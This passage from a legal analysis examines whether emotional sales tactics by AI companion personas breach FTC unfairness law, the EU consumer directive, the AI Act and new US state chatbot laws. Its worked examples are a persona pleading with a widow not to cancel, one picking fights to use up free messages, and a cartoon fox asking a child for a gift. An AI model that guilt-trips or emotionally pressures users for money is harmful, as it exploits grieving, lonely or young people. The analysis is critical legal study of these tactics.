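A user also cannot easily switch to another companion. Mufarrige recounts a point made at an FTC workshop in February 2026, that people may not want to leave a service that knows them for one that doesn't. The speaker was discussing personalised platforms in general, but the point applies much more strongly to companions. If a user has told her companion about her marriage, a competing app would have none of that history, even if it offered a kinder persona at half the price.

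The policy statement's restriction to "coercive-like practices" is still an obstacle to an unfairness claim, because one sad message is not coercion. Theo's conduct would be closer to coercion if he wrote every day until she paid. It would be closer still if the software reserved its strongest appeals for the users whose messages showed the most attachment, because the FTC could then point to a susceptible group that the operator itself had selected.

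Herrine, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes reinterpreting injury, avoidability and balancing as protections against domination. This would presumably suit the widow better, because it would give more weight to the operator's power over her than to the existence of a cancel button. But it is a scholar's proposal, and the FTC's current leadership talks in terms of consumer sovereignty.

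The deletion of memories may be a better target than the plea. In the Seventh Circuit's *Holland Furnace Company v. FTC* (1961), salesmen took apart people's furnaces and refused to reassemble them until the owners bought parts or services. Theo's operator likewise holds something the widow cares about and will destroy it unless she pays. If keeping a few pages of text costs next to nothing, the operator has little reason to delete them except to pressure her. The comparison is imperfect because the customers owned the furnaces, whereas the operator can say that memory is part of the service the widow has stopped buying. That answer is good if the operator told her so before she began confiding in Theo, but much weaker if she first learned it from him.

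The analysis differs for the other dialogues. Mia states her price plainly and follows up gently, and her user loses nothing by refusing. Even repeated requests would not necessarily help his case, since Dickinson explains that nagging becomes unlawful under deception law when users might reasonably conclude that an optional step is compulsory. The student who quarrels with Leo paid only $2.99, but she has a stronger argument than either of the other users that she could not reasonably have avoided her loss. If the operator timed Leo's jealousy to use up her free messages, she had no way of seeing the sales technique and so could not avoid it.

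### Whether comfort outweighs the harm

Companions comfort many people, and the operator would make that its main defence. Testimony from the 20-year-old who told Chen and Hiniker that his companion was worth the $40 would help. Subscriptions also pay for free users' conversations.

However, the FTC weighs the benefits of the sales practice, not of the whole product, so most of this is irrelevant. The widow would have had the same evenings with Theo if he had let her leave without an appeal. Companions can evidently work without such appeals, since Flourish, the wellness companion, produced no manipulative farewells.

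The operator's better argument is that users want characters with feelings, and a company that feared liability might make its personas bland for everyone to protect a few. Commissioner Joshua Wright made a similar objection when he voted against the Apple settlement. He argued that the unauthorised purchases affected "a minuscule percentage of total Apple consumers" and that changing the system would make it less valuable to others, as quoted in The Hill's *FTC Republican*. The Commission approved the settlement by 3 votes to 1.

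Wright's objection is weaker against a narrow remedy. An order could forbid appeals that tie the relationship to a payment, or only those sent in the weeks around a renewal, and still let Theo tell her on any other day that he missed her. This part of the test favours the widow more than the other two do.

### The case against stretching the law

The FTC's critics have a historical reason for caution. In 1978 the agency proposed restricting television advertising to children. Its options ranged from limiting adverts for sugary foods to banning all adverts aimed at the youngest viewers. It relied on a much looser idea of unfairness than today's, which let it condemn a practice as immoral or contrary to public policy without weighing the benefits. A *Washington Post* editorial said the plan would turn the FTC into a "great national nanny".

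According to Beales's FTC speech, Congress responded by letting the agency's funding lapse, which closed the FTC for several days, and by passing a law that stopped it from using unfairness in new rules restricting advertising. Congress did not reauthorise the agency for fourteen years, and when it did, in 1994, it added the three-part test. An FTC ban on emotional selling by chatbots would therefore rely on a power that Congress cut back because the agency had tried to protect a susceptible audience from persuasion.

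The comparison is strongest as an argument against a general rule for the whole industry. The FTC could instead sue one operator, using that company's own figures to show what the appeals cost its customers. The 1994 test was meant to allow this kind of case. Beales thought the FTC had become too timid about unfairness. He preferred using unfairness to straining deception law to find claims that nobody had made, because unfairness requires the agency to consider a practice's benefits openly. By that reasoning, unfairness is a more honest basis for the widow's case than arguing that "I will miss you" is a false statement.

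The current FTC has set a high standard of evidence for AI cases. In December 2025 it set aside its order against Rytr, a writing tool that customers could use to produce fake reviews. Mufarrige says the original complaint did not allege enough facts to show likely injury and did not account for AI's "obvious" benefits. The Rytr case concerned what customers might do with the tool, whereas an operator that tunes a persona to sell is responsible for its own sales technique. But a complaint against such an operator would face the same objection if it listed troubling transcripts without evidence of losses.

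In July 2026 the FTC itself faced the old accusation, over a proposed policy statement on the accuracy of AI systems. Consumer Finance Monitor's *FTC Takes Aim at AI Accuracy* (2026) reports that, under the proposal, companies are likely to be deceiving users if they steer a system's outputs "toward unexpected objectives" and away from what users reasonably expect. The FTC noted that consumers have learned to trust AI in many areas, including personal relationships, according to Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws*. The FTC was not writing about companions that sell, but its theory would apply to an operator that secretly tuned Leo to use up a student's free messages. It would help the widow less, because she can see what Theo is asking for.

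*The FTC's National Nanny Returns* (Techdirt, 2026), by Keith Fentonmiller, compares the proposal to the 1978 plan. Fentonmiller objects that the FTC did not identify a single deceived consumer. Fentonmiller also argues that decisions about what a chatbot tells people are editorial choices, which the First Amendment protects as it does video games.

The constitutional objection is weaker for a request for money, because US courts give commercial speech less protection than other expression, and none if it is misleading. The objection still has some force because Theo's message is true and is also dialogue from a fictional character. To restrict such messages, a court would have to separate the sale from the story, which is easy when Theo names Premium but difficult when Leo only picks a fight.

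## Undue influence and the vulnerable consumer in EU law

If Theo's plea is true, an American enforcer who objects to it must prove that it injured the widow. Under the UCPD, a European authority can stop a practice without proving loss, intention or negligence, even if the customer got what she paid for. But it must show that the operator put pressure on her decision, and it is doubtful whether one affectionate message from an invented character counts as pressure.

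### The order of analysis

The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) contains three layers of prohibition. It makes sense to start with the list of banned practices in Annex I, which requires the least evidence. Conduct not on that list may still be misleading under Articles 6 and 7 or aggressive under Articles 8 and 9. The last resort is the general clause in Article 5(2), which covers conduct that falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort consumers' economic behaviour.

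Several items in Annex I apply to companion products only in unusual cases. Item 26 bans "persistent and unwanted solicitations" by telephone, email or other remote media. It would probably cover a persona that asked for money every day after the user told it to stop, but Theo writes only once. Item 15 bans traders from falsely claiming to be about to cease trading, and item 7 bans false time limits. Item 28, on urging children to buy, matters for Pip. Item 30 is the closest to a persona's plea.

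### An honest appeal to pity

Item 30 forbids explicitly telling a consumer that, if he does not buy, "the trader's job or livelihood will be in jeopardy". A doorstep seller breaks it by saying that his boss will sack him if he goes home without an order. The ban applies even if this is true, presumably because the customer would be paying out of pity. European law therefore already treats one kind of truthful appeal to sympathy as unfair, a protection that American deception law does not offer the widow.

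Theo's words don't meet the definition because he says he will forget her and doesn't mention anyone's job. A persona might go further and say, "If you cancel, they'll delete me." Two parts of the wording would still make the definition hard to meet. The directive defines a trader as a natural or legal person acting for business purposes, or "anyone" acting on a trader's behalf. Theo speaks for the operator in an everyday sense, but "anyone" most naturally means a person. Also, a livelihood is a way of earning a living, and a deleted character loses no income.

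A lawyer for the widow could argue that a threat to someone's existence is worse than a threat to his job, so a ban on the lesser threat should also cover the greater. Courts would probably reject this. Recital 17 of the directive describes Annex I as the full list, and only the legislature can add to it. Courts also have a good reason not to extend the list by analogy, because an authority that relies on it doesn't have to show any effect on consumers.

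A small change to the script would remove the difficulty, because "The company that makes me will go under if people like you don't subscribe" is explicit and concerns the trader's own livelihood. An operator in the position of Character Technologies, which was losing at least $8 million a month, would probably break item 30 by having its personas say this, even though the statement would be true.

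### Whether affection is a position of power

If the list doesn't help, the next question for a truthful plea is whether it is aggressive. Article 8 has three elements:

1. The trader uses harassment, coercion (including physical force) or undue influence.
2. This significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice or conduct with regard to the product, or is likely to.
3. As a result, the consumer makes a transactional decision he would not otherwise have made, or is likely to.

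A court must judge harassment, coercion and undue influence in context, taking account of every feature of the practice. A single sad message hardly amounts to harassment or coercion, so a case against Theo's operator would depend on undue influence. Article 2 defines this as "exploiting a position of power in relation to the consumer" to apply pressure, even without using or threatening physical force, in a way that significantly limits the consumer's ability to make an informed decision.

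The definition does not limit where the power comes from, and the operator has a good deal of power over the widow. It controls access to the only copy of Theo, stores what she told him about her marriage, and decides when he writes to her.

The widow's better argument is that the operator controls Theo's memory, which she cannot replace. Her affection explains why the memory matters to her, but the operator would fairly answer that being loved is not the same as having power. Football clubs and pop stars also sell to people who adore them, and few would say that a fan club abuses a position of power by sending a renewal letter. However, a fan club cannot make a fan's favourite player forget him. By the same reasoning, the operator has much less power over Mia's user, who after three weeks stands to lose a picture.

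The words "informed decision" are a further problem in the true version. The widow knows the price and what will happen to the memories, so the operator could argue that her decision is informed. Article 8 refers to freedom of choice, which describes her difficulty better, but a court has to apply both provisions.

### The five factors in Article 9

Article 9 lists what a court must take into account when it decides whether a trader has used harassment, coercion or undue influence.

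| Factor | The plea to renew | The other dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Timing, location, nature or persistence | Theo writes the morning after she turns off renewal, but only once | Leo's quarrel fits if the operator timed it to use up the free messages |
| (b) Threatening or abusive language or behaviour | "I will forget you" is arguably a threat, since the operator decides whether it comes true | Leo's accusations are the nearest to abuse |
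| (c) Exploiting a misfortune or circumstance that the trader knows about and that is grave enough to impair judgement | Possible, because she is bereaved | Ada's user has just described her sleepless nights |
| (d) Onerous or disproportionate non-contractual barriers to exercising contractual rights, including leaving or switching | Weak, because she has already turned off renewal | None |
| (e) A threat of action that the trader cannot legally take | None, because the operator may delete the memories | None |

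There is some evidence on timing in real apps. In 2026, SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique, a law clinic at a Paris university, and BEUC, the umbrella group for European consumer organisations, published tests of three chatbots. A tester playing a man who wanted a girlfriend talked to Replika in half-hour sessions over about six weeks. The app increasingly prompted him to subscribe at moments of high emotional or sexual engagement. The character "seemed oblivious" to these interruptions, so they were not persona-driven solicitation, but factor (a) applies to the trader's conduct whether the prompt comes from the character or the app. The test involved one invented user and no fixed script, so it can't show how common such timing is.

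Factor (d) would apply more strongly if the widow had to argue with Theo before the app accepted her decision. She might also call the loss of Theo's memory a barrier to switching, but if the operator's terms say that memory ends with Premium, the barrier is contractual and the factor does not apply. The operator also has a defensible reason to delete the memories, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) limits how long companies may keep personal data. That reason is less convincing if she stays on the free plan and would agree to let the operator keep them.

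The factor on misfortune seems to fit her best, but each part of it needs proof. Bereavement is certainly a misfortune. It must also be grave enough to impair her judgement at the time of the renewal. By then she has already used Premium for most of a year, and many widows manage their money well. Chats in which she tells Theo every night that she can't cope would be better evidence than her husband's death.

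The trader must know about the consumer's misfortune. If no employee has read her conversations, the operator could argue that a company doesn't know everything in its database. That defence would be awkward because the operator charges her for a character who remembers what she tells him.

Finally, the trader must exploit the misfortune to influence her decision. Theo's message does not mention her husband. If everyone who turns off renewal gets the same message, the trader is exploiting attachment in general, not her loss. A message saying "You've already lost one person you loved" would use her bereavement to sell.

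Article 9 also mentions a "circumstance", so a lawyer could argue that her attachment to Theo is enough, even without the bereavement. The text doesn't require the circumstance to arise independently of the trader. But it must be grave, and fondness for a character usually isn't. A user who has stopped seeing her friends and feels unable to get through a day without the app would have a much better case.

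Ada's user fits this factor most closely. Her partner has left and she has barely slept. She told Ada this minutes earlier, and Ada uses it to recommend the drops. But Ada does not pressure her, since it suggests a product once and does not insist. The factors in Article 9 help a court apply the definition of undue influence but do not replace it, so the user must also show pressure. Her strongest claim is still that the operator hid the commission.

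### A courier at the door and a loan with insurance

The Court of Justice has considered what counts as pressure in two cases, neither involving a chatbot. In *Orange Polska* (June 2019), a Polish telecoms company sent couriers with contracts to customers, who had to decide whether to sign while the courier waited. *ECJ in Orange Polska* (2019), a post on a European consumer law blog, explains that the Court did not consider this aggressive in itself, even if the customer had no chance to read the documents beforehand.

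The Court described undue influence as influence that, through a certain degree of pressure, actively brings about "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will". The influence need not be unlawful. A courier could exert undue influence by doing something further that made the customer uncomfortable and confused the customer's thinking. For example, the courier might warn that anyone who signed later would get worse terms, that the company might suspend the service, or that the courier's employer could give him an unfavourable assessment if the customer refused.

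These examples considerably strengthen the widow's case. The reference to the consumer's will partly resolves the difficulty about informed decisions, since a person can know all the facts and still give in to pressure. Theo's warning that she will lose his memory resembles the warning about suspension. The courier's remark about his assessment is an appeal to sympathy, which the blog compares to item 30, although a bad assessment is much less serious than losing a job. The Court was therefore willing to consider under Article 8 an appeal to sympathy that the list might not cover, and "they'll delete me" could also qualify.

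But the examples can't mean that every true warning is aggressive, because then a shop could not tell customers that its sale ends on Friday. Item 7 bans only false deadlines. The pressure in the examples comes partly from a courier standing at the door waiting for a signature. The widow can read Theo's message when she chooses and take a week to answer. But she has confided in Theo for months, so Theo may have more influence over her than a courier she had never met.

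*Compass Banca*, decided in November 2024, is less favourable to the consumer. The Italian lender sold personal loans together with insurance for events unrelated to the loan, and customers signed both contracts at the same sitting. The insurance was optional, but the Italian competition authority found that many customers thought it was compulsory. The authority called the practice aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million (Hinrichs and De Hert, 2025, *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*).

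The Court of Justice held that presenting offers in this way, which it called framing, is not always aggressive. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024), on the same blog, quotes the Court's reasoning that framing "does not, as such, imply the existence of acts of pressure", even if it is likely to bias the customer. Framing could still be misleading if it left customers with a false impression, which the Italian courts had to decide.

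The ruling separates bias from pressure. In the farewell experiments by De Freitas and colleagues, curiosity held people longer than pleading did. A hint that makes someone curious involves hardly any pressure, so it is probably not aggressive, whereas pleading might be. Mia's blurred picture also relies on curiosity. By replacing pleading with curiosity, an operator could therefore hold users longer while moving away from aggressive practices.

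*Compass Banca* is more useful on remedies. The Italian authority wanted a seven-day gap between the two signatures. The Court accepted that an authority may order a cooling-off period once it has found a particular trader's practice unfair, provided no less intrusive measure would work equally well. An authority may not impose one on all traders as a precaution. For Theo's operator, an equivalent order would bar its personas from mentioning Premium for a week after a customer turns off renewal, though the widow could still renew during that week.

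### The average consumer and the vulnerable one

A court would consider how the message would affect a notional average consumer, not just how it affected this particular widow. The Court accepted in *Compass Banca* that cognitive biases can impair the decisions of even this reasonably observant and circumspect consumer. But the risk of a bias is not enough, and an authority must have "duly established" that the practice would materially distort that consumer's behaviour in the specific situation.

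Hinrichs and De Hert consider this threshold rather high, and expect courts in different member states to apply it differently. The best evidence would be an operator's comparison of customers who did and did not receive the plea. *Who is the average consumer?* adds that the debate about biases tends to neglect how relationships affect people's choices. This matters here because the widow may reason well and simply not want to hurt Theo.

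The Court's adviser in the case took a more generous view. *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024*, which does not bind the Court, says that the average consumer may be unable to act rationally when buying something people tend to buy "compulsively or while under emotional stress". It also rejects the bank's argument that, because the directive gives vulnerable groups special protection, everyone else must be able to look after themselves. If courts took the same view of companion products, the widow might be protected without belonging to a vulnerable group.

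The special category for vulnerable consumers in Article 5(3) is narrower than is often assumed. It applies where a practice is likely to distort the behaviour only of a clearly identifiable group who are particularly vulnerable to the practice or the product because of mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity, and where the trader could have foreseen this. The court then considers how the practice affects the average member of that group. The article does not list grief or loneliness as causes of vulnerability. Two other texts may support a broader reading, but neither can overrule the article. Recital 19 introduces a similar list with "such as", which leaves some room for other causes. SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC also point out that the European Commission's 2021 guidance treats vulnerability as something that can depend on a person's situation.

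Article 5(2) provides an easier way to take the widow's situation into account. If a trader directs a practice at a particular group, the court considers the average member of that group, who needn't have any infirmity. An operator that sends a plea only to subscribers who have just turned off renewal is targeting such a group. Its average member has paid for months, talks to the persona often and has something to lose. This person is still reasonably observant and circumspect, but is much more like the widow than like someone who downloaded the app yesterday.

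### Decisions to stay, and the general clause

The last element of an aggressive practice is its effect on a transactional decision. The definition covers decisions about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right, including decisions not to act. Turning renewal back on and leaving it off are therefore both transactional decisions.

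It is less obvious whether staying in a conversation counts as a transactional decision. A user who answers one more message has not bought or paid for anything, unless messages cost coins. The Commission's 2021 guidance treats continuing to use a service, for example by scrolling through a feed, as a transactional decision. The guidance doesn't bind courts, but it is consistent with the Court of Justice's view that entering a shop can be one.

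On this reading, "Please don't leave, I need you!" could be aggressive even if nobody mentions money. The reading would also help the student who quarrelled with Leo, because she would only have to prove that pressure from Leo kept her arguing, not that the quarrel made her buy 100 more messages.

The general clause can still apply to practices that are neither misleading nor aggressive. It does not require pressure, so it might apply to the curiosity tactics. An authority would have to show that the operator fell short of the skill and care that consumers can reasonably expect, by the standard of honest market practice or good faith. Companion products are too new to have a settled standard. An authority could cite Flourish, the wellness companion that produced no manipulative farewells. An operator could respond that competing apps produced many, although a common practice isn't necessarily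 an honest one. The authority would still need evidence that the tactic materially distorted consumers' decisions.

### The AI Act's ban on manipulation

Two bans in the EU's AI Act cover similar conduct. Article 5(1)(a) prohibits AI systems that use subliminal techniques or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that take advantage of people's age, disability or particular social or economic circumstances. Both bans apply only if the system's aim or effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

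SciencesPo's DIGILAW Clinique and BEUC argue that "purposefully" refers to the product's intended use rather than its developers' intentions. On this reading, the requirement is easier to prove, because an authority would not need evidence, such as an email, that somebody planned to manipulate users.

The main obstacle is the harm threshold. The Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the prohibited practices use companion apps as examples of both prohibited and permitted practices. According to the same report, the prohibited example is an app that manipulates users and also causes dependency and addiction, which can lead them to harm themselves or others. The report criticises this approach for tolerating manipulation up to a certain point. Its executive summary also says that the threshold often excludes psychological harm, but its analysis finds that the guidelines recognise psychological,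 financial and economic harm as well as physical harm, so the difficulty is mostly how severe the harm must be.

Another year of Premium would hardly be significant harm to the widow, and a $2.99 pack of messages certainly isn't significant harm to the student. A user who spent her savings on gifts for a persona, or one whose dependence made her ill, could meet the threshold. Under the UCPD, by contrast, a single unwanted renewal can be enough, because an authority has to show an effect on a decision but not the extent of the damage.

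On the report's reading of the Commission's guidelines, the AI Act's ban on exploiting vulnerabilities does not cover loneliness or grief, which are both relevant to companion products. Article 5(1)(b) is limited in this respect to disability and specific social or economic situations, and the guidelines treat loneliness and grief as neither. The widow would have to rely on Article 5(1)(a), which doesn't require membership of any group but has the same threshold. The UCPD's list of vulnerabilities also omits grief, but a court can consider it under the directive's factor on misfortune.

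### BEUC's position and the fine against Replika

BEUC wants new legislation. Its *Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2025) cites a 2024 Commission review of EU consumer law, which estimated that unfair online practices cost consumers at least €7.9 billion a year and found legal gaps and great uncertainty about how the existing rules apply online. The 2026 report with the law clinic says that the UCPD "lacks force" in digital settings because its average-consumer standard does not account for the imbalance of power between platforms and users. It recommends that the AI Act recognise psychological damage from dependency and emotional manipulation without requiring physical harm, and that a Digital Fairness Act ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation.

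The report is persuasive about the AI Act but less so about the UCPD. Its chapter on the directive deals mainly with misleading marketing, such as Character.AI's old slogan "AI that feels alive", and barely covers undue influence. It does not examine whether a court would treat a persona's plea as pressure, so its conclusion that the directive is too weak is premature for this kind of selling. Based on *Orange Polska*, an authority would have at least a reasonable argument against Theo's operator under current law.

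In May 2025 Italy's data protection authority fined Luka, which operates the AI companion Replika, €5 million under the GDPR. It found that Luka had not identified a legal basis for processing users' data, had an inadequate privacy policy and did not verify ages sufficiently. The fine did not concern Luka's selling practices. In Italy, the competition authority, which fined Compass Banca, handles cases about aggressive selling.

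## Selling to children, and the new laws written for companion chatbots

The widow's case is difficult because she is an adult who knows what she is paying for. When Pip, the cartoon fox, asks a ten-year-old for a birthday scarf, a much simpler rule protects the child in Europe. Several American states have passed laws on companion chatbots and minors, and two of these laws explicitly mention requests for gifts.

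### Direct exhortation

Item 28 of the UCPD's Annex I bans advertisements that include "a direct exhortation to children" to buy the advertised product or to persuade their parents or other adults to buy it for them. The ban protects children from direct exhortations "without imposing an outright ban on advertising directed at children" (Recital 18). Even in an app used mainly by ten-year-olds, a banner may therefore show a scarf and its price, but it may not say "Get your scarf today!" or "Ask your dad for it."

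Companies usually argue either that the advert did not address children or that the exhortation was not direct. Germany's Federal Court of Justice considered both points in a case about *Runes of Magic*, a free online fantasy game that sold equipment for players' characters. The operator had urged players to grab an offer and give their armour and weapons "that certain something". Two lower courts saw nothing wrong with this, but the Federal Court ruled against the operator in July 2013 and confirmed its decision in September 2014. The court thought the advert addressed children because its text used the informal "du" and youthful slang. It also considered the exhortation direct, even though players had to click a link to see the goods.

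Critics objected that adults who play online games also call each other "du". The test would be useless for companion products, since a persona that acts as a friend says "du" to everybody.

The Dutch consumer authority, ACM, used the same rule against *Fortnite* in 2024 and fined Epic Games €1,125,000 for two violations. The law firm CMS's *ACM fines Epic Games after ruling Fortnite encouraged children to buy* describes one as promotional videos that urged children to buy items or to persuade adults to buy them. The other was the use of 24-hour countdown timers on items that stayed on sale for an average of 15 days. ACM also issued a binding instruction to stop a third violation, a shop design that made children decide about unclear and complex offers under time pressure.

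Epic went to court and lost on every point in January 2026. According to ACM's *Ruling of the District Court of Rotterdam* (2026), the judges agreed that the authority should assess the practices from the perspective of children under 18. *Dutch court upholds Fortnite fine for UCPD violations* (2026), a post on a European consumer law blog, reads the ruling more cautiously. It says the judges did not examine the difference between young children and older teenagers in detail, because they thought it might affect the size of the fine, which Epic had not contested. The ruling therefore gives only moderate support for treating a 17-year-old as a child under item 28.

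The court also held that ACM did not have to prove that Epic's practices had influenced children, because a plausible analysis was enough. ACM had cited research in which 37% of children who played the relevant version of the game made in-game purchases, and many of them regretted it. Epic could still appeal to the Dutch Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, and according to the blog it might, since the company seemed to want a precedent on principle.

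In March 2025 the European Commission and national consumer authorities, led by Sweden's, took up the case of *Star Stable*, an online horse-riding game with many young players. They objected to adverts that urged children to buy in-game currency or get an adult to buy it, and to time-limited offers that hurried children, and they asked the company to propose commitments. They also published principles on virtual currencies, under which games should show prices in real money as well as in coins, while Pip's gift screen shows them only in coins.

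Item 28 fits Pip's request better than it fits any of these games. The game companies could dispute whom their adverts addressed, but Pip is writing to one girl who has told him she is ten. He names the scarf and the price and asks her to get it. The operator might reply that a line of dialogue is not an advertisement. The UCPD doesn't define the word, but a related EU directive on misleading advertising defines advertising broadly, as any representation a business makes to promote its goods or services. The operator might also say that "Could you get me the red scarf?" is only a question, but friends usually phrase requests as questions, and a ten-year-old understands that this is a request. An authority would probably win on both points, and it would not need to show that she bought anything.

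### Characters that look sad

The operator could try to avoid item 28 by rewriting the scene so that Pip never asks. Pip might instead look at the scarf in the shop window and sigh, then cry if the girl closes the shop.

Children's apps have used this design for years. In a 2019 paper, Meyer, Radesky and colleagues reported finding advertising in 95% of 135 apps that were popular with children under five or that young children in a pilot study had played. In one, *Doctor Kids*, a cartoon character started to cry if the player left the shop without buying anything. The 2022 research by Radesky and colleagues that Chen and Hiniker cite looked at apps that children aged three to five used. These studies count how often a design appears but don't measure how much more children spend when the character cries.

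A crying fox is probably not a direct exhortation, because he does not tell the girl to do anything. The Dutch ruling suggests another way to challenge the tears. ACM objected to the design of Epic's shop under the UCPD's general clause, arguing that professional diligence requires traders not to exploit predictable weaknesses in how people decide, and the court agreed. Article 5(3) of the directive also names age as one of its few vulnerabilities, so a Dutch authority could assess the tears by their likely effect on an average child. The authority would need more evidence than under item 28, including a plausible account of how the tears change what children buy.

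American broadcasting has a closely relevant rule against "host selling", in which the host or a character of a children's programme promotes products to the programme's audience. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) objected to the practice in 1974, reasoning that young children trust such characters and have trouble distinguishing their advice from an advertisement. Under the rule, a cartoon fox could appear in an advert for scarves, but not during or next to his own show. The advertising industry's self-regulatory body for children's advertising has a similar guideline.

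"Host selling" describes Pip's conduct better than any modern term does, and the rule against it applies whether or not the character is sad, truthful or persistent. But the FCC's rule binds television broadcasters and cable operators, so it doesn't cover an app, and the self-regulatory guideline is voluntary.

Talking toys could raise the same problem. In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several toys that run on language models. When the tester said it was time to leave, some expressed dismay and encouraged the tester to keep playing. One teddy bear, FoloToy's Kumma, discussed sexual fetishes and told testers where to find knives, and its maker suspended sales for a time. The findings PIRG emphasised did not concern purchases. A toy without a screen cannot take payment from a child, so to sell anything it would have to say something like "Ask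 Mum to get me the winter pack." Item 28 forbids this if the toy says it on the seller's behalf.

Some American legislators want to keep such toys off the market temporarily. In 2026, New York's legislature passed a five-year moratorium on AI toys for children, during which a task force would study how the toys affect development, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*. Public Citizen's tracker of state bills, *Protecting Children from Manipulative AI Chatbots*, lists similar proposals in California, Pennsylvania and Maryland, though Maryland's had failed by June.

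### Washington's clause on spending

By September 2026 twelve states had laws on companion chatbots (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*). Most are about suicide, sexual content and reminders that the chatbot is not human. Washington's seems to be the first to address persona-driven solicitation, though it does not use that term.

Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026), or HB 2225, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires operators to take reasonable measures against "manipulative engagement techniques" aimed at minors. The last of the eight it lists is soliciting gifts, in-app purchases or other spending "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship with the AI companion".

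The word "necessary" makes the clause narrow. It would clearly apply if Pip said "I can't be your friend unless you get me the scarf". But he appeals to her pity without suggesting that the friendship depends on the scarf, so read literally, the clause does not cover what he says.

The girl's parents could answer that "framed" refers to the impression the message gives. A ten-year-old who hears that everyone forgot her friend's birthday may well conclude that a real friend would buy the present. Their reading is sensible for a law meant to protect children, but a court could accept or reject it.

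The clause fits Theo's message to the widow almost perfectly, because he makes their relationship depend on her paying for Premium. It covers such threats whether or not they are true, a large advantage over deception law. But the widow is an adult, so the clause does not protect her.

The sentence that introduces the list creates another uncertainty, because it describes manipulative techniques as ones that cause the chatbot "to engage in or prolong an emotional relationship with the user". An operator could argue that a chatbot's request for a scarf is only an attempt to make a sale and doesn't prolong the relationship. The better reading is that the legislature counted everything on the list as such a technique, because otherwise the clause on spending would have very little effect.

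A message that fits the clause breaks the law only if the operator knows that the user is a minor or the chatbot is "directed to minors". The girl has told Pip her age, but the operator may argue that no employee knew it. A cartoon fox suggests a product for children, though plenty of adults like cartoon animals. HB 2225 neither defines "directed to minors" nor lets an agency clarify the phrase by regulation (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of Chatbot Laws*).

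The law also requires only "reasonable measures". An operator that instructs its model not to ask minors for gifts, tests it and corrects failures could comply even if Pip occasionally asks for a scarf, but an operator that wrote the birthday scene itself could not. The transcript is the same in both cases, so an investigator would need the company's internal records to tell them apart.

Another exception covers video game characters, but only if they talk only about the game and can't discuss subjects such as mental health. Pip wouldn't qualify if he can chat about the girl's day at school. The neighbours in a life simulation such as Enjoy-AI Town might qualify if their conversation is limited enough.

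An operator's violation of HB 2225 automatically counts as an unfair or deceptive act under Washington's consumer protection law. The state therefore would not have to argue about how a reasonable user would understand a companion's claims, such as one about a fox's birthday.

### Other states' laws

California has two relevant laws. SB 243 has applied since January 2026, and the governor signed SB 1119 in September 2026. SB 1119 is known as Adam's Law after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, reports that OpenAI supported SB 1119. Its clause on spending, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), repeats Washington's nearly word for word. In October, New York's governor signed a law that takes a different approach.

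| Law | What it says about spending or appeals to emotion | When its rules for minors apply | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | Nothing | The operator knows the user is a minor | Since January 2026; SB 1119 repeals its rules for minors |
| Oregon SB 1546 | Nothing on spending, but no simulated distress, guilt or appeals for sympathy when a minor wants to leave | The operator knows or has reason to believe the user is a minor | 1 January 2027 |
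| Washington HB 2225 | No requests for spending framed as necessary to the relationship | The operator knows, or the chatbot is directed to minors | 1 January 2027 |
| California SB 1119 | The same as Washington | The operator must determine each user's age or protect everyone as a child | Mostly 1 July 2027 |
| New York S. 9051-B | Nothing on spending, but no emotional appeals or claims of a personal relationship | Unless the operator has checked the user's age and does not know the user to be a minor | 1 January 2027 |

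SB 243 does nothing about the child's gift. Its special rules for minors deal with disclosure, breaks and sexually explicit material.

Oregon's law would not help much either. Pip appeals to the girl's sympathy, but she has not said she wants to leave. Its rule against such appeals would apply if she said it was bedtime and Pip then mentioned his lonely birthday, whether or not he asked for a scarf. Oregon also restricts statements that simulate emotional dependence on the user, but according to Gluck's comparison, that restriction is part of a rule about making people think they are talking to a human. A child is unlikely to think that Pip, a fox, is human.

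Under SB 1119, Pip's request raises the same question about "necessary" as in Washington, but other provisions might also apply. Operators must clearly label any advertising they display to a child. SB 1119 doesn't specify whether a character's request for one of the operator's own items is advertising. If it is, the operator would have to label Pip's birthday wish as an advert, which would presumably make it less persuasive. The law also requires operators to take reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming that it is capable of emotion, or that it understands the child because of a special relationship with her.

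The default settings in SB 1119 may matter more than any rule about what Pip says. For children under 16, the app must turn off memory of earlier conversations unless a parent turns it on. Without that memory, Pip has much less of a relationship with the girl to use in selling to her. Sessions end after an hour, the daily limit is two hours, and the app may not send push notifications. The operator must also assess foreseeable financial harm to children before it releases a new chatbot.

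SB 1119 defines dark patterns as any design choice that substantially impairs "user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". That definition might suit this case, but the ban covers only the screens for safety features and parental controls, not the shop.

New York's law covers Pip's request most clearly, although it does not mention money. *S. 9051--B* (New York State Senate, 2026) prohibits any output that suggests the companion is a real or fictional character that is "human, alive, or experiences human emotions", and any output framed as an emotional appeal. When Pip the fox says he is sad about his birthday, that output breaks both rules, whether or not he mentions the scarf. The operator also may not use personal matters that the girl told Pip more than twelve hours earlier. The law makes no exception for operators that took reasonable measures.

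For children in New York, the operator would have to remove most of what makes Pip a companion, which would also remove the request for the scarf. Washington's approach is less strict, since a companion may keep its personality if it does not tie the relationship to spending.

### If the user is 19

Suppose that the user is 19 instead of ten, that the app is not aimed at children, and that Pip writes the same message.

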